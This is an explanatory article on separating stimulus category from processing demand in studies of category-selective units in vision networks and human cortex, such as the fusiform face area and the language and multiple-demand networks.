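# Telling stimulus category from processing demand when testing for specialised units in neural networks

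## Two explanations for a unit that prefers one kind of image

In vision science, a category-selective response is a stronger response to one kind of thing, such as faces, than to the other kinds tested. Neuroscientists have described such responses in regions of the human brain since the 1990s, and researchers now look for them in artificial neural networks that recognise images. These responses are harder to interpret than to measure, because categories can also differ in how people process them. For example, people recognise a face as a particular person, but usually identify a chair only as a chair. A part of a brain or a network may therefore respond more to faces because of what faces are, or because of how much processing it takes to recognise one.

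Suppose a researcher shows a network 200 photographs of faces and 200 of chairs, and finds a unit (a single computing element) whose average response is 2.0 to the faces and 1.0 to the chairs. At least three explanations fit this result.

Under the category explanation, the unit responds to faces as such. A face should therefore activate it whatever the network uses the face for, even if the task is only to detect whether the image contains one.

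According to the demand explanation, the unit helps the network make fine distinctions, and it prefers faces only because they are hard to tell apart. The network was trained to distinguish hundreds of people, who all have two eyes above a nose and a mouth, but to give every chair the same label. Under this explanation, the unit would have preferred chairs if the network had been trained to distinguish hundreds of individual chairs and give every face the same label.

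Under the image-feature explanation, neither of these matters. Faces are rounded, while chairs have straight edges and thin legs. A unit that responds to rounded outlines will therefore respond to faces, but also to oranges and clock dials.

### Units, regions and contrasts

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many units in successive layers. A unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. In a common design its output is

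a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The output a is the unit's activation. The first layer works on the pixel values of the image. The last has one unit for each possible answer, and the highest activation there is the network's answer.

Many vision networks are convolutional, which means that a layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. A filter that matches vertical edges produces a map of activations that are high wherever the image has a vertical edge. Researchers often summarise this map by its average or maximum and treat the filter as one unit.

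A network's weights start at random values, and training adjusts them. The training program passes a labelled image through the network, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a very large number of images. Nobody assigns a unit to faces, so if a trained unit "prefers" faces, which in this field means it responds more to them, the preference came from those small corrections. That is why its cause is open to question. Once trained, a feedforward network passes each image through its layers once, with no loops. The same image therefore always produces the same activations, and it is not obvious how difficulty could show up in them.

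Much of the evidence about the human brain comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity by a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, or voxels, each containing a great many neurons. In these studies, a brain region is a patch of neighbouring voxels that researchers treat as a whole. The measurement is much coarser than in a network, because "the region responds to faces" describes the combined response of a vast number of cells.

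Almost any picture evokes some response in visual cortex, so researchers use a contrast, the difference between the responses in two conditions. Subtracting the response to scrambled faces from the response to faces identifies regions that respond to faces, while subtracting the response to other objects identifies regions that respond to faces more than to objects. A functional localizer is a standard contrast that a laboratory runs to find the region in each participant before testing it on new material. Almost the same procedure works for a network. Researchers pass both sets of images through it, subtract the average activations, and keep the units with the largest difference.

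Finally, a lesion removes a component's contribution. In a network, the researcher sets a unit's output to zero and records which tasks the network then does worse on. In people, strokes and injuries cause lesions, and researchers can briefly imitate the effect of a lesion with magnetic pulses through the scalp.

### What a contrast leaves in

A contrast cancels only what its two conditions share, and two categories of object can differ in many ways. Animals generally have curvy shapes while tools tend to be elongated, as *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency* points out, and visual and conceptual differences between categories often vary together. Categories can also differ in where they appear in the visual field. Areas for faces and areas for written words both respond best to images at the centre of gaze, according to *The position of visual word forms in the anatomical and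 representational space*.

Researchers still disagree about how much of category selectivity such features explain. In *On the partnership between neural representations of object categories and visual features*, Bracci, Ritchie and Op de Beeck discuss findings which suggest that apparent category selectivity depends on more basic visual features. The findings come from pattern analysis, which compares the pattern of responses across many voxels instead of the average response.

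*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports evidence that these regions respond to the category itself and not only to the low-level features that go with it. The researchers fitted network models to recorded brain responses without building in any hypothesis about categories, and category-selective units still emerged. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is weakened because the researchers had used category localizers to choose the regions in advance. They therefore ran another analysis that didn't require choosing regions beforehand, and again found selective responses for a limited set of categories.

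Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025) criticise the category account on other grounds in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, but they also judge the evidence for visual features relatively weak. In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, van Dyck and Dobs say it is still unclear which object properties best account for the responses. The image-feature explanation is therefore still a plausible alternative, and any test of category against demand has to rule it out separately.

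Differences in demand between the two sides of a contrast are harder to see. In a typical localizer, as Ritchie and colleagues describe it, participants either just look at the pictures or do a one-back task, pressing a button whenever a picture repeats. The instructions are the same for faces and objects, but the processing they require can differ. Spotting a repeat among forty faces requires telling very similar things apart, whereas a glance at the overall shape is enough if the forty objects include a kettle, a shoe and a lamp.

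### Several things called demand

Researchers use "difficulty", "effort" and "load" to mean at least four different properties of a task, and an experiment that controls for one property may leave the others uncontrolled.

Task difficulty is defined by behaviour, with harder tasks producing more errors or slower responses. Naming a chair in thick fog is difficult in this sense, even though "chair" is a very coarse answer.

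Executive effort is the attention and memory that a task requires beyond seeing the images. If participants must press a button when a picture matches the one three places back, they have to keep a running list of recent pictures in mind and update it with every new one, even if the pictures are easy to see.

The level of categorisation is how specific the answer must be. Depending on the task, the correct answer for the same photograph could be "car", a particular model of car, or "my neighbour's car".

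Similarity among the items is how alike they are, regardless of the question asked about them. Telling two strangers apart and telling two brothers apart both require identifying an individual, so the level of categorisation is the same, but the brothers look more alike.

These properties tend to increase together in ordinary life. Identifying an individual usually means choosing among similar alternatives, which usually takes longer. Writers therefore shift from one property to another, and separating them takes deliberate experimental design. For the face-preferring unit above, the processing-demand explanation concerns level of categorisation and similarity, because executive effort has no obvious counterpart in a network that passes each image through its layers once.

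Expertise is distinct from all four because it describes the viewer's history, specifically long practice that has made a fine discrimination easy. A birdwatcher who names a warbler at a glance is categorising at a fine level, among very similar birds, with few errors and little effort. Practice has made the task less difficult without changing the level of categorisation or the physical similarity of the birds. Most adults have similar expertise with faces.

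This matters for the expertise hypothesis, the claim that the brain's face area serves fine discrimination within any category the viewer has mastered. Like the demand reading, the hypothesis concerns fine discrimination, and people sometimes treat it as a version of that reading, but it is not a claim about difficulty. If a region's response to birds grows while a person learns to identify them, the task is getting easier during that time, so errors and slow responses cannot explain the growth.

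### A response and a role

A unit or region is "category-selective" if it responds more strongly to one category than to others. It is "specialised" for a task if that task depends on it more than other tasks do, and the evidence for this is which tasks fail when it is removed. People readily infer the second property from the first, but neither implies the other. A made-up example with two units, four faces and four chairs shows why.

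| | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Face 4 | Each of four chairs | Average, faces | Average, chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A, from the opening case, responds twice as strongly to faces, and any localizer would find it. But its activation is the same for every face, so it carries no information about who is in the picture. It could help detect that a face is present, but if twenty other units do the same, unit A would be selective without being specialised, because setting it to zero wouldn't reduce the network's performance.

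The localizer would miss unit B, because the unit's average responses to faces and chairs are equal. But unit B could still be specialised for identifying faces without being selective for them. It responds differently to faces 1 and 3 than to faces 2 and 4, and it responds the same way to every chair. If no other unit separates the faces this way, removing unit B will impair face identification, but it will not remove any information that distinguishes the chairs.

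Mahon's 2022 handbook chapter, *Domain-specific connectivity drives the organization of object knowledge in the brain*, draws a corresponding distinction for the brain between activation evidence (such as fMRI) and causal evidence (such as the effects of injury, stimulation and surgery). In his account of a typical discovery, researchers vary the pictures until they find the type that drives a region most. They then test whether the eyes or the arrangement of the features matters, and name the region after that type of picture. He warns that in this process "the data become the theory". Saying that the face area is specialised for faces adds little to the observation that it responds most to faces. For Mahon, a description of selectivity is a starting point for a theory of what a region does. He also argues that only a network of connected regions, not a single region, is specialised for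 a domain, which he defines as a type of computation that serves some behavioural goal. On his account, a region can belong to such a network without showing any category preference of its own.

Damage to visual cortex provides causal evidence about face recognition. Some patients lose the ability to recognise faces after such damage, a condition called prosopagnosia, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents the selective form of this loss as evidence of specialised mechanisms. But Ritchie and colleagues write that deficits confined to faces are the exception when researchers test such patients systematically with other kinds of object. Even a deficit confined to faces is not conclusive evidence of a specialised mechanism, because damage to a general mechanism might show first in whichever task was hardest.

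Showing that a unit or brain area has a specialised role also leaves open how it acquired that role. The brain's visual word form area responds to written words and is in much the same place in different people, and damage to it leaves people specifically unable to read. Mahon accepts that it has every mark of specialisation. But writing was invented far too recently to have shaped the brain's evolution, so something else must explain the area's location, such as its connections with other regions.

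### Whether "category" means one thing

In the 2024 preprint of *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, Ritchie and colleagues argue that "category-selective" has no settled meaning, because researchers define "selective" in ways that are not equivalent and use "category" for different types of things.

Research practice supports the first complaint. Some researchers count a region as selective for whichever type of stimulus it responds to most strongly. Mahon cites a stricter rule, that the response to the preferred type must be at least twice the response to any other. The unit in the opening case passes this test when chairs are the only comparison, but would fail if dogs were also tested and produced an activation of 1.6.

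*Active vision is linked to category selectivity in the individual brain* distinguishes how sharp the response pattern for a category is from how much cortex responds selectively to it, and notes that the two can in principle vary independently. A person could therefore have a large face area but an indistinct face pattern, and it is unclear whether that person's cortex would be more or less selective for faces. The extent of selective cortex is at least a stable trait, since estimates from odd and even scanning runs correlated at 0.92 for the right face area and 0.82 for the left word area.

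The second complaint is that the supposed categories, such as faces, bodies, scenes, tools and words, are not alternatives within one scheme of classification, as "chair" and "table" are. Ritchie and colleagues argue this using faces and scenes. They only mention words in a list, but the point applies to words too. A face is part of an animal. A scene is a setting in which objects stand, and may well contain faces, although experimenters usually choose scene pictures without people or animals. A written word is a symbol that exists by convention, and it stays the same word in another typeface. Wen and Bi (2025), in *Visual cortex through the lens of language*, a commentary on the paper, agree that it is not always clear what forms a relevant category.

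The paper's main empirical argument is about sampling. Ritchie and colleagues took fMRI data from THINGS, a large public set of object pictures, and looked at a face-selective region in three participants. When they averaged the responses to nine face concepts and nine object concepts, they got the familiar result of a high response to faces and a low response to objects. When they plotted all 720 concepts in order of response, they found a skewed distribution with a single peak and no visible boundary between the two groups. The strongest responses were to animals and body parts as well as some faces. They conclude that "one cannot infer selectivity from selective sampling". They extend this point to work on neural networks, where they think researchers have used the same few categories to confirm the familiar result without testing it.

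A smooth ranking is compatible with the category explanation. A photograph of a dog normally includes the dog's face, and pictures of many other things include a face or something like one, so a region that responded only to faces could also produce a smooth ranking across concepts. But the ranking does undermine the inference from a difference between two averages to a boundary between two categories.

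Ritchie and colleagues propose behavioural relevance instead of categories. On this view, visual cortex represents whatever properties matter for a type of behaviour, such as social interaction, navigation or handling objects. Several groups had reported cortex selective for food, but Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, found that graspable foods and tools evoke similar responses. The apparent selectivity for food may therefore have been a response to things people pick up. In other studies, participants learned to read fonts whose letters were pictures of faces or scenes, and the fonts came to evoke greater responses in regions already associated with ordinary reading as the use of the pictures changed.

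The proposal is still a sketch. Replying to commentaries, Ritchie et al. accept that some raised important issues about how much it differs from category selectivity, and that much theoretical and empirical work remains.

If the critique is right, the question "does this unit respond to faces or to demand?" is badly put, because "faces" may refer to the top of a ranking rather than a class. It would be better to ask whether the response depends on what is in the picture or on what the system has to do with it. The 720-concept ranking cannot be used to tell these apart, because the participants did only one task. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution might have a different shape under another task. In this respect, their argument makes it more important to control for demand.

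It also divides "task" into behavioural relevance (which properties matter) and processing demand (how much work it takes to extract them). A jogger who stops avoiding a dog and decides to pet it needs different information about the dog, but that information may be no harder to extract. Changing an experiment's question from "is this a face?" to "who is this?" changes both relevance and demand, so either could cause a larger response to the second question.

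The choice of comparison also matters more. Faces and cars make a reasonable pair because both come in kinds, subtypes and individuals, so a researcher can ask for the same level of categorisation in each. For scenes and words, the researcher has to invent the levels. For example, an individual scene could be a particular kitchen or one view of that kitchen, and an individual word could be a string of letters or a single printed copy of it.

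This uncertainty is smaller for networks, because the training labels determine which categories the network had to distinguish and how finely. A researcher can also train a second copy on different labels. To find out whether a unit's response drops sharply at the edge of a category or declines gradually, the researcher still has to show the unit images of many kinds of things.

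## Experimental designs that separate category from demand

Researchers can separate category from demand by varying them independently. Having participants do an easy and a hard task with each of two categories gives four conditions to compare instead of two. Psychologists call this a factorial design and say it crosses two factors, category and difficulty.

### Four conditions instead of two

Suppose participants see two pictures in a row and decide whether they show the same item. The items look very different in the easy conditions and very similar in the hard ones. The table gives made-up responses for three brain regions.

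| | Easy faces | Hard faces | Easy chairs | Hard chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Region B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Region C | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A researcher who measured only hard faces and easy chairs would get 2.0 for the faces and 1.0 for the chairs in both region A and region B. Measuring all four conditions shows that region A responds more to faces at either level of difficulty, while region B responds more to hard stimuli, whatever their category.

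Three numbers summarise each row. Writing EF and HF for the responses to easy and hard faces, and EC and HC for easy and hard chairs:

main effect of category = (EF + HF)/2 − (EC + HC)/2

main effect of difficulty = (HF + HC)/2 − (EF + EC)/2

interaction = (HF − EF) − (HC − EC)

The interaction measures how much more difficulty raises the response to faces than the response to chairs.

| | Category | Difficulty | Interaction | HF − EC | EF − HC |
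|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Region B | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Region C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Comparing hard faces with easy chairs (HF − EC) can't separate the category effect from the difficulty effect, because the difference always equals their sum.

Region C's category effect is as large as region A's, but difficulty adds 1.0 to its response to faces and nothing to its response to chairs. The overall difficulty effect of 0.5 is the average of the two, so it is inaccurate for both categories. Such a region might process faces and require more processing when the faces are more alike, in which case its response can't be attributed to category or demand alone.

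Interactions can depend on the scale of measurement. If a region's responses were 2.0, 4.0, 1.0 and 2.0, in the order of the table, the interaction would be 1.0, but difficulty would double the response to both categories, so the interaction would disappear on a log scale. Region C doesn't have this problem, because no change of scale can turn a flat response to chairs into a rising one.

Researchers can also cross difficulty with type of task instead of image category. Jung, Rice and Lambon Ralph (2021), in *The neural bases of resilient semantic system*, scanned 41 people while they judged the meanings of words or pictures and matched scrambled patterns, with easy and hard versions of each task. The intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal lobe, responded more in the hard condition of both tasks, as region B does. Areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes behaved more like region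 C, responding to the meaning task and more strongly when it was hard.

Their experiment also shows how a crossed design can go wrong. For 21 participants, the easy meaning task used concrete nouns and the hard one used abstract nouns, so the conditions also differed in content. The other 20 judged similar material in both conditions but had 2.5 seconds per item in the hard one instead of 5. In the inferior frontal gyrus on both sides of the brain, the response to the meaning task rose with time pressure and fell with abstract words. The two groups also did different meaning tasks, so the cause of this reversal is uncertain, but a conclusion about "difficulty" from either group alone would have been wrong for the other.

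The difference in difficulty between the easy and hard conditions may also be larger in one task than in the other. In the group with abstract nouns, difficulty affected both accuracy and speed differently in the meaning task than in the pattern task. Such unequal differences can produce an interaction in a region that responds only to difficulty. For example, region B would look like region C if hard faces were much harder than hard chairs.

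Finally, an interaction can appear in a region that neither task activates. In the medial prefrontal cortex, activity fell below its resting level in both tasks. It fell less when the meaning task was harder and more when the pattern task was harder. The interaction alone wouldn't show that activity was below rest, so researchers need to report the response in all four conditions.

### The multiple-demand network

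Several regions of the human brain resemble region B. These frontal and parietal regions, called the multiple-demand network, respond more to the harder version of many different tasks. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* (Fedorenko, 2014) reviews how researchers established this. In 2000, Duncan and Owen pooled published experiments that had made tasks harder in five ways: more items to remember, a longer time to remember them, a stronger impulse to suppress, an unfamiliar task, or a stimulus that was hard to perceive. All five manipulations activated similar frontal and parietal regions.

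Averaging data across people can make separate neighbouring regions look like one. In a 2013 study, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher therefore gave the same people several tasks, including arithmetic, verbal and spatial memory, and the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The regions that responded more to the hard versions of these tasks than to the easy ones overlapped within individual brains.

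Subtracting an easy version of the same task helps remove activation that comes from seeing the stimuli and responding. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* reports that the activation maps for 12 reasoning and memory tasks overlapped by 0.8 on average, where 1 is complete overlap. But the baseline was rest, so some of the overlap could come from looking at a screen and giving answers, which all the tasks involved.

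The most useful experiments on category test each kind of stimulus at different memory loads. In *Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex estimated within the individual respond differentially*, nine people did easy and hard versions of a running memory task with letters, faces, scenes and words. A prefrontal region associated with cognitive control responded more to the higher load in all four categories. A neighbouring region that belongs to the language network showed no reliable effect of load in any category, even words. *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals* reports the same load effect across categories for the wider control network in 15 people.

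*Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain* (Assem, Shashidhara and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to hearing. Thirty-seven people viewed pictures (faces or houses) on one day and listened to sounds on another. They had to detect when an item matched the previous one in the easy task, or the one three places back in the hard task. The group's hard-versus-easy maps for pictures and sounds correlated at 0.96 across the cortex. The correlation within single participants averaged 0.71, and no region of the multiple-demand network showed a significant difference between the two senses.

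When Assem and colleagues instead compared the easy task with a blank fixation period, 41 of the network's 56 regions responded significantly more to pictures than to sounds. This is consistent with the first result, because subtracting the easy condition from the hard one cancels any preference that is equally large in both. A region with responses of 1.5, 2.5, 1.0 and 2.0, in the order of the first table, would have a category effect of 0.5, a difficulty effect of 1.0 and no interaction. Its hard-against-easy contrast would be 1.0 for both faces and chairs, hiding the region's preference for faces. The contrast can therefore show that a region responds to demand across categories, but not that it has no preference among them.

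*Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* points out that a region can appear general because it contains several groups of neurons, each specialised for something different. Region B would give the same results if half its neurons responded only to difficult faces and half only to difficult chairs. Recordings from monkeys suggest that individual cells do account for some of the flexibility. In an experiment Fedorenko describes, frontal neurons in macaques distinguished cats from dogs after the animals had learned that distinction. When the animals learned to sort the same pictures in another way, the same neurons came to distinguish the new groups.

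### Matching difficulty

Instead of crossing the factors, a researcher can adjust the tasks until people do equally well with both categories. In the first table, this means comparing hard faces with hard chairs. Region A responds at 2.0 to hard faces and 1.0 to hard chairs, while region B responds at 2.0 to both, so its preference disappears. Region C responds at 2.5 and 1.0 and still looks like a plain face region, because a matched comparison doesn't show how responses change with difficulty.

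Tasks have to be matched on response time as well as accuracy, because people can trade speed for accuracy. Yarkoni (2010) points out in *time-on-task effects in fMRI research* that finding a red X among other letters is easy if you have five minutes to look. Two tasks with equal error rates may therefore have taken people different amounts of time.

Even matching both may not equalise the effort. Benn, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, asked whether language helps people sort objects. One theory holds that words are especially useful for sorting by a single feature, such as "things that are yellow", because the word keeps attention on that feature, and less useful for groups whose members share many features, such as animals. An earlier study supported this by finding that people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain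 damage, had particular trouble with single-feature groups. But sorting by one feature also requires ignoring all the others, which may take more effort. A stroke that damages language areas can easily damage parts of the multiple-demand network too, because some of these areas lie next to each other.

Benn and colleagues repeated the patient test with 11 people who had aphasia, 9 healthy people and 13 people with Parkinson's disease. Participants picked the members of a named group from 20 pictures. Those with aphasia were about 95% correct for both single-feature groups and the others. A second study used an easier layout, with one picture at a time, and included five people with severe naming problems. They were 87% correct for single-feature groups and 90% for the others, a larger gap than in the comparison groups, as the theory predicts. However, two of the five sorted as accurately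 as people without aphasia despite scoring only 1 and 4 out of 60 on a naming test, so severe trouble with naming doesn't always impair sorting, even by a single feature.

The team then scanned 14 healthy adults during the one-picture version. They located each person's language network by subtracting the response to lists of made-up words from the response to sentences, and the multiple-demand network by subtracting an easy spatial memory task from a hard one. Performance in the sorting task was almost perfectly matched:

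| | Single-feature groups | Many-feature groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| Average response time | 0.81 s | 0.84 s |

The language network responded no more to sorting than to reading made-up words, and far less than to reading sentences. It also responded equally to the two types of group. The multiple-demand network responded clearly to sorting, and slightly more to single-feature groups (estimated difference 0.19, p = 0.025), although performance was the same for both types.

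Benn and colleagues interpret the small difference in brain response as extra effort. That is plausible, because accuracy near 95% leaves little room for errors to reveal a difference in difficulty, and people can keep their score up by trying harder. But the brain response is the only sign of that effort. The difference wasn't significant in any single region of the network, and in 14 people it could be due to chance or a few awkward groups of items. The classification of the groups is also debatable, since "things that fly" counted as a many-feature group even though having wings identifies most of its members. The finding about language is stronger, because the language network barely responded to either kind of sorting.

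### Making the control condition harder

A stricter test makes the comparison category more difficult, so that difficulty alone would produce a stronger response to it. In the first table, this means comparing easy faces with hard chairs. The result equals the category effect minus the difficulty effect, so its sign distinguishes a region that responds only to category from one that responds only to difficulty. Region A still responds more to faces, by 1.0, while region B now responds more to chairs, also by 1.0.

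The standard language localizer compares sentences with lists of made-up words. The lists are harder to read and remember, and Fedorenko reports that the multiple-demand network responds more to them. Language areas respond more to the sentences, and general effort can't explain this preference because the made-up words take more effort.

The test assumes that demand raises the response, which isn't true of every brain region. The default mode network is a set of regions that become less active during demanding tasks, and researchers find it by subtracting the hard condition from the easy one. A region that gave 2.0 in every easy condition and 1.0 in every hard one would pass the test as a face region even if it had no preference for faces. Participants may also give up if the control task is too hard, and then they put less effort into the condition meant to demand more.

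A condition can also be harder in one respect and easier in another. Made-up words are harder to remember, but they have no sentence meaning to work out. The reversed contrast rules out general effort as the cause of the response to sentences, but language areas could still be responding to the amount of linguistic work, which would be a demand specific to language.

### Graded difficulty and unrelated tasks

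With two levels of difficulty, a researcher learns only whether the response rises. Four or five levels show whether it rises steadily, levels off, or falls again once people stop trying. They also make it easier to compare categories at equal accuracy. Suppose people are 80% correct on faces at the second level and on chairs at the fourth. A region that follows task difficulty should respond equally at those two points. Plotted against accuracy, its responses to both categories should fall on one curve, whereas those of a category-selective region would form two.

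A response that rises smoothly with difficulty can still be misleading if each step changes the picture. Adding fog makes chairs harder to recognise but also lowers the contrast, so a region whose response depends on contrast would produce an equally smooth curve. Raising the memory load avoids this problem because the pictures stay the same.

Another control is to give participants a task that has nothing to do with the category, such as pressing a button when a small symbol appears. The decision and the key press are then the same for faces and chairs, so any remaining difference can't come from the instructions. It can still come from processing that people do without being told to, since most people can't help recognising a familiar face or understanding a conversation they overhear. A more absorbing task might suppress this processing. For example, activity in the language network falls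 substantially when a hard perceptual task draws attention away from speech or text. But if a category preference disappears under such a task, the researcher doesn't know whether demand had caused the preference or whether the participants stopped processing the pictures.

### The language network across six tasks

*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (Gao, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these controls. Fifty-two people read 12-word sentences and lists of 12 made-up words, one word at a time, while doing different tasks. Each person completed three to five of six versions.

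| Version | Task with sentences | Task with made-up words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Press a button when a picture of a finger appears | Same |
| 2 | Decide whether a test word appeared anywhere in the sentence | Same |
| 3 | Decide whether a test word was the last one | Same |
| 4 | Read a question and a sentence that answers it, then press a button | Version 2 task |
| 5 | Read a sentence, then answer a question about it | Version 2 task |
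| 6 | Read a question and answer, then judge whether the content is positive or negative | Version 2 task |

Only the first three versions fully cross the material with the task. In versions 4 to 6, the sentences and the made-up words usually came with different tasks, so a difference in response to them could come from the material, the task or both. Version 4 is still a useful baseline for versions 5 and 6 because it has a similar amount of text and almost no task.

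The left-hemisphere language network responded more to sentences than to made-up words in all six versions, typically several times more. Its location also hardly depended on the task. Gao and colleagues measured the overlap between maps of the network on a scale from 0 to 1. Two maps from the same person overlapped by 0.59 on average when the task was the same and by 0.50 when it differed. Maps from different people doing the same task overlapped by only 0.13.

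The multiple-demand network, by contrast, responded more to the made-up words in versions 1 to 3, where the task was the same for both materials. When people read sentences, it responded more during every demanding task than during the matching button-press version. Across all 12 combinations of material and version, its average response was higher where accuracy was lower. The language network's average response showed no such relation.

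Demand did have some effect on the language network. Its response to sentences was higher in version 2 than in the easier version 3, and higher in versions 5 and 6 than in version 4. Across the sentence conditions, lower accuracy went with a larger response, but there was no such relation for made-up words. This resembles region C. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations that their data can't separate. Attention may strengthen the response directly, or people may silently repeat a sentence to answer a question about it, so that the harder task gives the language network more language to process.

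Activity patterns across voxels showed the same division. In the left-hemisphere language network, patterns were more consistent for sentences than for made-up words by 0.36 on a transformed correlation scale, and more consistent with a demanding task than without one by 0.13. In the left-hemisphere multiple-demand network, the corresponding differences were 0.11 for the material and 0.28 for the task. In the right-hemisphere language areas, the two effects were about equal.

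A localizer contrast can mislead when it changes the task along with the material. Gao and colleagues mention studies in which people listened to sentences and answered questions about them, then in the control condition listened to reversed speech and reported whether it ended with a beep. Subtracting the control condition from the sentence condition gives a map that combines the language network with the multiple-demand network. A researcher who labelled the whole map "language areas" would include some areas that appear only because answering questions is harder than detecting a beep.

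### Correcting for response time

When the conditions differ in difficulty and it is too late to change the design, researchers sometimes try to correct for response time statistically. They do this because stronger neural activity and longer activity can produce identical fMRI signals, as Mumford, Bissett and colleagues (2024) explain in *The response time paradox in functional magnetic resonance imaging analyses*. Suppose a region is equally active while a person decides about a face and about a chair, but the decision takes 1.2 seconds for the face and 0.6 seconds for the chair. For such short events the signal grows roughly in proportion to duration, so the response to the face will look about twice as strong.

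An fMRI analysis predicts the signal a region would produce if it responded to each condition, then estimates the weight each prediction needs to fit the recording. If every trial is modelled as equally long, the weight for faces includes the effect of the extra 0.6 seconds. One correction is to make each predicted response last as long as the person took on that trial, as *Cortical interactions during the resolution of information processing demands* did. Another is to include response time as a covariate, a variable that accounts for the part of the signal that rises and falls with it. Few researchers have done either. *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* cites a survey of 170 fMRI studies in which only 9% had modelled response time.

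Response time is not always a good measure of demand, though. The participants given a shorter deadline by Jung and colleagues responded faster and less accurately in the hard condition. A correction based on response time would have treated that condition as less demanding. In the sound task of Assem and colleagues, accuracy fell from 92% to 78% between the easy and hard versions, but the average response time barely changed, from 1.31 to 1.33 seconds. The extra work in that task is keeping several sounds in memory, which continues between responses.

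Correcting for response time can also remove the effect under study. If people take longer over faces because a face region is doing additional work, subtracting everything that varies with response time will make the region look less selective than it is. A covariate measured with error causes the opposite problem, because it leaves some of the confound in the data. In *Improving the validity of brain-behavior associations*, Poldrack warns that including badly measured covariates can raise the rate of false findings, in some cases to nearly 100%. He still considers response time a major potential confound in every task-based fMRI study.

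A correction for demand based on each participant's average speed may be wrong for the trials within a participant. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) used data from more than 4,000 people and found that relations between brain activity and behaviour reversed depending on whether they compared different people or followed the same person over time.

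### Confounds in pattern decoding

Demand can be harder to remove when researchers use decoding, in which they train a program to identify the experimental condition from the pattern of activity across voxels. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) showed in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* that common forms of decoding leave in confounds that an ordinary comparison of averages removes.

In a hypothetical experiment, ten people sort pictures by one of two rules. Five find rule 1 harder and five find rule 2 harder, and a brain region responds 0.5 more to whichever rule the person finds harder. The average difference between the rules is zero, so an ordinary analysis correctly finds no preference for either. A decoder trained separately on each person can use the difference in either direction. If it guesses the rule correctly 70% of the time for every person, the group average is 70%,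 well above chance, and the region appears to represent the rules when it only follows difficulty. In *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, a comment on Todd and colleagues' paper, Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014) attribute the problem to the use of a summary statistic without direction, because decoding accuracy shows that two conditions differ but not which way. Todd and colleagues object only to claims that a region represents particular information. As Discover's *fmri more voxels more problems* explains, they do not dispute the claim that activity in a region predicts behaviour.

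Gao and colleagues also used decoding, in 21 participants and only for versions 1 to 3. A decoder distinguished sentences from made-up words with 69% accuracy in the language network and 56% in the multiple-demand network, where chance was 50%. Accuracy for distinguishing the three tasks was 40% and 42%, respectively, where chance was 33%. Before decoding, they removed differences in each region's average activity, but demand can also change the pattern across voxels. Made-up words were the more demanding material in all three versions, so the 56% may reflect difficulty rather than information about language.

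## The dispute over the fusiform face area

The fusiform gyrus is a ridge along the underside of the brain. In most people, a patch of it, usually larger on the right side, responds more to faces than to other objects. Neuroscientists call this patch the fusiform face area. Since the late 1990s, they have disagreed about whether it is specialised for faces or serves any fine discrimination that the viewer has practised for long enough.

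Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) named the area in *The Fusiform Face Area*. They scanned 15 people looking at faces and at assorted common objects. In 12 of them, part of the fusiform gyrus was significantly more active when they looked at faces. Other groups had already reported face responses in visual cortex, but Kanwisher and colleagues used the difference in activity to locate the area in each person separately, then ran further tests inside it. In *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, Kanwisher (2017) attributes the paper's impact more to this method than to its findings.

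### The expertise argument

People have years of practice at recognising individual faces, but they recognise the objects used in the early scans only by kind. Comparing faces with these objects therefore changed the category, the level of categorisation and the amount of practice together, and any of these could have produced the stronger response to faces.

Isabel Gauthier was finishing a doctoral thesis on this idea at Yale when the 1997 paper appeared. Gauthier (2017) recounts in *The Quest for the FFA led to the Expertise Account* that the idea came from behavioural experiments rather than brain scans. Turning pictures upside down impairs recognition of faces more than of aeroplanes or flowers, and psychologists had taken this as a sign of a process reserved for faces. In 1986, however, Diamond and Carey found a similar effect in dog-show judges, which suggested that long practice at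 telling similar things apart could also produce it.

In Gauthier's version of the expertise hypothesis, the face area supports only expertise in telling apart many objects that share the same parts in the same arrangement, as faces share eyes, a nose and a mouth. Expertise with letters or musical notation engages other brain areas, which she considers consistent with the hypothesis. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders can explain a missing effect by saying that the expertise was of the wrong kind. Her group therefore looks for independent evidence of the right kind of expertise in people's behaviour. With faces, people tend to take in all the parts at once and have trouble judging one part while ignoring the rest, which psychologists call holistic processing. If training produced holistic processing of some new object but no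 response in the face area, that would count against the hypothesis.

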